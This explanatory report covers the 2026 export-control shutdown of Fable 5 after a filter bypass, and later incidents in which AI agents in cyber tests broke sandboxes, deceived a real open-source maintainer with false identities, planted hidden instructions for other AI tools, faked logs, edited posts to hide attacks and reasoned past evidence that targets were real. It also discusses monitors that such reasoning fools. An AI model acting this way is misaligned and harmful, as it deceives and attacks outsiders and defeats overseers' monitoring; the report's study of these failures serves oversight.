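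Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of this test. Days after the June executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

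Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The word "now" suggests that the new filter was the reason. But if CAISI also thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the filter changed less than his wording implies.

As conditions for lifting the licence requirement, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

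### What the finding showed

Officials saw the bypass of Fable 5's filters as a route to dangerous hacking abilities. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, so someone who got past the filters might be able to use everything Mythos can do. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its AI "czar", said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had passed the level Mythos set.

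Anthropic called the finding narrow and tested whether other models could do the same. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

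Both sides could be right, because Anthropic tested what the researchers had obtained, while the officials worried about what someone else might obtain next. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it believes the Amazon bypass reached only into this margin. The best evidence for that would be a failed attempt to use the same method on plainly dangerous tasks, such as building a chain of exploits, but *Redeploying Fable 5* doesn't describe one.

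Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. In its 12 June statement, it mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, but in its 30 June account it mentioned the exploit code. A planner who relied on the first statement would have missed the most worrying part of the report.

Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who read it and wrote, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She argued that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask and that the model had done what it was meant to do. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research.

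Unlike most commentators, Moussouris had seen the evidence, although Anthropic had chosen her to read it. Her argument is limited because attackers and defenders look for vulnerabilities in much the same way, so the researchers' defensive purpose doesn't show that the bypass was useless to criminals. Anthropic's filters are also supposed to block requests to find vulnerabilities, because the purpose is often unclear. The safeguard therefore failed by the company's own standard, even if the result was harmless.

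Several facts remain in dispute:

- **Whether Anthropic refused to act.** Sacks said the administration had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source at Anthropic said the 90-minute deadline came without any details of the threat.
- **Whether the government had approved the release.** A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that it had. The source who spoke to Axios went less far, and said that officials knew of the plan and did not object.
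- **Whether the government had asked Amazon for the tests.** An unnamed source told Politico that it had asked for feedback on the model, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Amazon would not discuss it.
- **Whether anyone had misused the bypass.** Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used it. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations.

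The suspicion about China matters most because, if it was correct, someone hostile was already exploiting the gap, and officials had a much better reason to act within hours. Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence officials had.

It is also uncertain how much the decision depended on Amazon's report. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he referred them to CAISI.

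### What a planner should ask of such a report

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions about the evidence and the procedure (Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Many of these questions could be asked about any report of failed safeguards.

A planner should find out whether anyone other than the original researchers has reproduced the result on the same version of the model. The House members asked which evaluators had contributed to the decision. CAISI was an obvious candidate because it already had a testing agreement with Anthropic. The work need not take long, since by the evening of 12 June Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and checked the results against other models.

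The planner also needs to know how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already get. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

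By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on both the help it gave and its range. There is little public evidence of how much effort an attacker would need. The companies drafting the scale sell the products it would be used to rate, so a government would want its own testers to do the scoring.

The developer should have a chance to reply, because it knows the safeguards best and can spot mistakes in the report. Anthropic told officials by phone on 12 June that other models could do the same, but failed to persuade them. Anthropic said the officials had given it only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics. A longer call might not have helped, because the two sides needed a tester who could check Anthropic's claim before the deadline.

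Finally, officials should decide at the start what evidence would make them lift the restriction. Here the condition kept changing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official at first said Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems. Press accounts then reported that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many experts think is impossible for any current model. The government eventually accepted a filter aimed at one technique, together with Anthropic's commitments.

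### The legal basis

Executive Order 14409 gave Lutnick no power to block a model, so he used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department had never before sent one that covered every foreign national in the world.

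Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. His order also covered users in Canada and Britain, which are not among those countries.

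It is also unclear whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown notes that BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that put remote use of cloud software outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which would probably have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

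The department could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model by training their own on huge numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because under the department's own rules the possibility of obtaining a technology does not count as its release.

Experts differ over how serious these problems are. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

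### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. At the government's request, it limited the launch to a small group of partners, reportedly because of similar worries about hacking. Federal officials had individually cleared about 20 partners, according to Exploring ChatGPT's *Washington Clears GPT-5.6* (2026). Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* noted that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the models broadly.

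Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer therefore does not violate the order by releasing a model without asking the government first, and the government maintained that GPT-5.6 did not need its approval.

But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but Kessler's testimony supports its argument. He told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the order's voluntary path. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer would take a government request seriously.

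Some observers had wondered whether officials were singling Anthropic out. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay to GPT-5.6 as a sign of an industry-wide policy. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order, with the threat of criminal penalties, after hundreds of millions of people had gained access to its model.

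The critics are largely right about the effect. In the summer of 2026, two leading developers waited for the government's agreement before releasing their best models to the public. Under an ordinary licensing system, though, they would have known what they had to do to qualify. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), not even the administration seemed to know what would satisfy it. An official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz rated Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, below Mythos, but officials still asked OpenAI to hold it back.

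The administration's allies were divided too. By the end of June, Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, was warning that the government departed from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The government has still not published its review framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, points out that outsiders don't know whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access it needs to test American models.

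### An emergency power and its standard of proof

Many critics of the June order accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said so on the day it received the order, and asked for a transparent process set out in law. The case for such a power is strongest when a model runs on its developer's own servers, because officials can have it switched off within hours and restored later if they were wrong. If they wait for complete proof, attackers may exploit the gap in the model's safeguards.

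A mistaken shutdown still has serious consequences. Legion LegalTech described the harm to its business as "existential", and the British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been using Fable 5. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. That would damage the voluntary testing system.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes requiring the government to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and to send the finding to committees in Congress within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would write the finding and BIS would enforce it. The Commerce Department would also publish which capabilities trigger a review,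 how severe a flaw has to be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The Center for American Progress also wants court review and possibly a power for Congress to overturn a restriction.

Kessler doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials may well want flexibility because the technology changes every few months, but published criteria would also help the government. Developers could fix problems before launch and would have less reason to hide them.

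The requirement of ongoing harm is too strict. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a bypass of Fable 5 that led to harm. Under this rule, officials would have had to wait for an attack even if Amazon had found a universal jailbreak. A better rule would require evidence that serious harm is likely, including a reproduced test and a comparison with other available models.

Time limits and courts would have made little difference in June. The controls lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have shortened them, and Legion's lawsuit ended without a ruling. Requiring a written finding would have helped more, because someone would have had to test Anthropic's claim about other models and record the result for a court to examine later. In a real emergency, officials could suspend a model for two or three days while CAISI prepared the finding.

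## Reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions

In the months after Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 for exploit code and got it, AISI and several AI companies reported that agents had attacked real people and organisations without being asked to. One of the best-documented cases happened inside AISI, a government testing body.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that began as a routine comparison between a new cyber range and one AISI already used. It covers 122 runs by seven models, including 43 by Claude Mythos 5 and 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, an agent worked on a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI kept the agents in virtual machines, separate from its other systems, but gave them open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters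 against hacking requests.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. AISI does not treat the 19 as separate incidents, because most came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project unrelated to the exercise to accept malicious code. It also left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts this among the first public incidents in which an agent tried to deceive identified real people.

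The attempt failed and caused no known harm, but parts of it came close to succeeding. A suspicious member of the public had tested the code in an isolated environment that the agent could briefly access, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. AISI acknowledged that only human vigilance had stopped some of the attempts, with no technical barrier as a backup.

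AISI noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and declared an incident. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

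AISI gives several causes. A mistake in the task prompt led some agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

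Willison was surprised that AISI had not limited the agents' network access. Given that and the missing filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". He is right about how the agents could reach strangers, but the open network does not explain why one agent spent days deceiving them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were stunts to show off the developers' products. That fits AISI's case poorly, since AISI has no product to sell and the report exposed AISI's own mistakes.

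AISI staff must now justify internet access each time, and AISI is adding to its cyber ranges the finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run, adding checks that a task can be solved in the intended way, and searching its past tests for similar behaviour. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, made the same point about monitoring in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, warning that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

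### What 10 runs out of 122 can show

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. A sample of this size leaves a lot of uncertainty, which a confidence interval expresses as a range. The Wilson interval works well for small proportions. If p is the observed proportion, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.082 and n = 122, the interval is centered at about 9.5% with a margin of about 5 percentage points, so it runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. That is a reasonable range for the underlying rate in this test, with the same mix of models, if the runs were independent.

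The permissive conditions are one reason not to apply this rate to products on sale, and the missing filters are another important one. Anthropic checked its own three main incidents from that summer and found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all of them.

The 8.2% also combines seven models that behaved very differently. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in one run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's. Mythos 5's rate was therefore 9 in 43, or 21% (interval about 11% to 35%), while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 1 in 35, or 3%. The other five models had no such runs in 44, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 8%. Without Mythos 5, the overall rate would have been 1 in 79, or 1.3%.

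The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents used this material. According to CyberScoop, GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left behind. Its one bad run might therefore have gone differently if it had been tested alone. Because the runs influenced each other, the 122 runs provide less information than 122 independent trials would. If they provided only as much as 61 independent trials, for example, the interval would widen to between about 3.6% and 17.8%.

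Planners can still learn from the count that the behaviour occurs in more than one developer's models, and that anyone running a hundred similar tests with the same lack of controls should expect to see it. But it would be a serious mistake for officials to apply the 8.2% figure to agents working in a hospital or a bank.

### Follow-up tests of the same behaviour

AISI then investigated why the agent did this. During the incident, Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulator with no internet connection to replay the run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information showing or suggesting that the maintainer was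 a real person who had no part in the test.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When asked directly, however, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, even with only about four of the additions. Adding a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack greatly reduced the attacks, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A clear prohibition is therefore worth including in a test, but the test also needs barriers that can stop an agent that ignores the prohibition.

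The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often bad. It frequently cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. Every invalid reason the researchers catalogued supported continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They had little information about how Anthropic trained the model and acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

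Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1% of runs. When Mythos 5 did not try this, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to open an account. A model better at getting past those obstacles might attack more often.

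Both low and high scores in this test are hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models did well, with low scores, but their reasoning showed much more often that they suspected their behaviour was being tested, so they might act differently elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra scored high, but in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it may be more careful when it believes its surroundings are real.

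In Anthropic's own simulation of one of its incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. In AISI's simulation, they delivered malicious code 1% and 0.3% of the time, respectively. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different actions. Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both simulations, so its ranking as the worst model is more reliable than any of the percentages.

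### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI published first, disclosing on 21 July that its agents had stolen test answers from Hugging Face. It had put the agents in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that installed software for the test. *AI Safety* (2026), a scholarly summary of the summer's incidents, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. An early account had mentioned only two agents, probably because OpenAI was running many copies of the same models.

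OpenAI later published more cases. By 16 October there were 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). AISI's figure is also 19, but it counts individual actions in a single test.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its old test records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. In the most serious of the three cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular, which builds such tests, describes the same kind of error in *Addressing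 Recent Incidents*. It had thought that its invented company name was unused, but the name matched a real web domain.

Anthropic later added a fourth break-in to the list. It also disclosed false visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which TechRadar dates to 18 July.

The agents reached the internet for different reasons in the three tests. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic's got out because a barrier was missing by mistake, and AISI had decided not to use one. Planners need to know the cause to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's case calls for extra layers of containment, because developers can't patch a flaw they haven't discovered. Checking the connection before the test could have prevented Anthropic's case, and reviewing the old decision not to use a barrier could have prevented AISI's.

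First explanations can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to operational failures and wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Someone who read only the July report might have fixed the network settings and considered the problem solved.

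AISI's alarms detected its incident while the tests were still running. Anthropic's first search of its records missed some tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit research organisation that was to investigate independently. One of these tests involved the fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

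The wider search found all four known cases, which is some evidence that it worked. But an AI reviewer can be misled by the reasoning it reads. Anthropic tested separate monitors that check a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the PyPI case because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Disclosure times also varied widely. AISI published on 4 August, a week after its alert, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). TechRadar reported that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. That was even longer than OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. A long delay leaves the affected organisation unaware that it should change its passwords or check its records.

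The number of published cases is a poor guide to which company's agents are most dangerous. The White House has demanded disclosure, but developers still decide how hard to look and what to release. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will probably find more cases than one that never looks. A TechRadar contributor counted roughly 30 published accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and put the likely total at over 80 by his own tally. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

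Independent investigators reduce this problem. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. AISI is also sharing its records with METR. Some evidence doesn't depend on the developers. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues cite a September report by the research organisation Transluce on AI agents' attempted hacks, which had left traces on a public website. Also in September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks but have no regulatory powers, according to ExecutiveGov.

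### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. Besides the summer's incidents, the practices draw on NIST's existing guide to cyber incidents and on CAISI's experience of testing models, according to ExecutiveGov. Much of the advice deals with the kinds of failure that AISI and the developers had just reported.

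The practices are based on the agencies' definitions of a control incident and a near miss. A control incident is a significant uninstructed action that compromises an operator's limits, and a near miss is an event that risked becoming one. According to the National Law Review, these limits can be "explicit or implicit", so the definition covers the AISI case, where nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave strangers alone.

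US law defines a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is a computer system or its information. A control incident is one that an AI system causes. Some events are both, such as the Hugging Face case, which was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Other control incidents involve no hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. A reporting system built around hacked computers could easily miss an AI system's false tip to the police.

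NIST staff had noticed this gap by May. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) told an agency workshop that month that NIST's guide covered incidents in which AI was the victim or target, but not those in which it played other roles, such as deceiving people for an attacker.

The agencies exclude actions that an adversary directs, whether through prompt injection or weaknesses secretly built into a model. This separates attacks from cases in which the agent itself departed from its task, which need different remedies. The distinction is harder to make when agents influence one another. In AISI's test, later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them. The definition doesn't make clear whether the earlier agent counts as an adversary, and a strict reading could exclude the later agents' actions.

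The ten practices follow five phases:

| Phase | What the agencies ask of operators | Related event in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1–2) | Limit agents to the access they need, send internet traffic through a monitored gateway, hold drills | AISI gave its agents open internet access |
| Detect (3–4) | Monitor agents' reasoning and actions, keep monitors and logs out of their reach | General security monitoring caught AISI's case on the fourth day |
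| Respond (5–6) | Preserve models and logs, stop the agents involved, pause similar ones | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| Recover (7) | Check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it | Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the PyPI case |
| Report (8–10) | Tell affected parties and the government, share lessons publicly | AISI notified GitHub, the site hosting the targeted project, before publishing |

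Some of the advice addresses weaknesses in the 2026 reports. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so operators should not rely on settings that nobody has checked. The agencies also recommend that people verify the key facts of an incident and cross-check with AI models from a different family. Under this advice, Anthropic would not rely on Claude alone to review Claude's transcripts.

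Another practice is to assess the risk before each training run or test, with senior leaders satisfied that it is acceptable. This might have led AISI to reconsider its internet access in July. But one assessment can cover several runs, so an organisation could still rely on an outdated one.

Recovery is more complicated if an incident happens during training. Penalising a model for the behaviour might teach it to hide it next time, so the agencies advise recovering in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. The National Law Review's account gives no method for doing this. The shutdown advice applies only if the operator can still stop its agents, so emergency plans for loss of control have to cover the case where it can't.

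### What NIST's workshop found missing

NIST held its workshop on 14 May, two months before OpenAI's first disclosure. ExecutiveGov reported that participants found gaps in each stage of incident response. Ordinary security tools monitor networks, devices and user accounts, and may miss a change in a model's behaviour or an agent's misuse of its legitimate access. Participants wanted tools that also record an agent's reasoning.

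They also doubted that disconnecting the affected machine, the usual way to contain an attack, would work on an agent. An agent may be using several online services at once, so responders also have to cancel its passwords and permissions. AISI's case partly supports this. AISI isolated its own machines within an hour, but the agent's accounts and messages were still on GitHub, and AISI needed GitHub's help to remove them.

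A model may respond differently each time, so investigators who rerun an incident once may not reproduce it. AISI's follow-up study therefore replayed the same moment 25 times for each version of the evidence. AISI could do this only because it had kept complete records. A company that deletes its logs after a week, or never sees the model's reasoning because a supplier holds it, could not do the same.

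Participants therefore wanted contracts to require suppliers to report incidents, preserve evidence and allow audits. They also asked for common formats so that reports from different organisations could be compared. But the records investigators need include what people typed into the system and what it produced, and these may contain medical details or trade secrets. MeriTalk reported that participants recognised the conflict between keeping such records and protecting what is in them. NIST plans further work on logging and information sharing, but its road map has no deadlines.

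### How much the practices can do

The October practices cover only part of the workshop's list because they concentrate on developers and testers. CISA said the practices were meant to address agents with "reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. There is a good case for starting there, because the incidents at AISI and the break-ins at Anthropic occurred in tests with safeguards turned off. Few organisations run such tests on the most capable models, so a short document can reach most of them.

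The people affected were mostly outside the organisations running the agents. TechRadar's contributor points out that none of the outside organisations affected was training or testing an agent at the time. The document says its practices "may also apply" to organisations that use agents, but it has no separate advice for a company that finds someone else's agent in its systems. The contributor recommends that such companies keep their own access logs and check an agent's account of its actions. This advice is sound because AISI's agent edited its own posts after someone challenged it.

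He also notes that operators following the practices would monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other services. The May workshop had called for better control of these accounts and tokens, so a lack of warning is unlikely to explain the omission.

The law does not require developers to follow the practices. Existing duties still apply, including reporting certain cyber incidents to CISA, but everything specific to control incidents and near misses is optional. The National Law Review, written by lawyers who advise companies on such matters, still expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That could give companies a strong reason to follow the practices, but it would take time, and a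 court would usually become involved only after someone had been harmed.

Legal risk could also make companies less open. The agencies want operators to share timelines and transcripts with the people affected, while the National Law Review advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations so they can keep some material confidential. A company expecting a lawsuit will be tempted to share as little as possible, and near misses are the easiest to keep quiet because no victim knows about them.

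Developers that choose to report send their accounts to CAISSI and the NSA. These accounts could give federal officials a fuller picture than the developers' public posts, particularly of near misses. Unless CAISSI starts publishing again, everyone outside government will still depend on what developers choose to make public.

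## Legal duties to report incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose break-ins that their agents carried out in summer 2026. Several governments already had laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, but California officials decided that the best-known break-in, at Hugging Face, was not covered by the state's law.

### The rules in four jurisdictions

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that only the European Union and China required incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California passed its own law, SB 53, that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Illinois has since enacted one too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

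The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Article 73 separately requires incident reports to national regulators for AI systems in high-risk uses.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China |
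|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | AI service rule since August 2023, cyber incident rule since November 2025 |
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's | Illegal content from an AI service, or a serious cyber incident on an operator's network |
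| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Promptly for content, 1 to 4 hours for most cyber incidents |
| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services. In 24-hour cases, police or another suitable authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services. In 24-hour cases, as in California | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
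| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | Mostly outside the duty | Mostly outside the duty | No duty specific to AI |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public disclosure | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

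New York lawmakers weakened the state's law before it took effect. They reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, which starts when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Unlike California, New York does not protect employees who report their own company.

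China's deadlines are the shortest, but they mostly concern other events. The 2023 rule covers the content an AI service generates for its users. The cyber incident rule applies to whoever runs the affected network, so if an agent broke into a company's network, the company would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not have to.

Nobody outside government can yet tell how many reports these laws have produced. Developers and the public can submit reports to California through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the state will not publish its first anonymised summary until after 1 January 2027. New York's first summary will follow a year later. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San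 Francisco news site.

### How the Hugging Face break-in escaped California's law

SB 53 had been in effect for seven months when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if somebody dies or is injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in did not cause harm on that scale.

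The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported, so this category comes closest to what happened. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes deception during the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

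A stricter regulator could have challenged that reading and argued that the faked logs were reportable. The statute excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. The regulator would also have had to show that the faked logs demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is harder when the agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

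The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers run tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a law that made them report every instance would penalise the most careful developers. But it doesn't allow for the possibility that a model affects someone outside the test. A better exclusion would end as soon as that happened.

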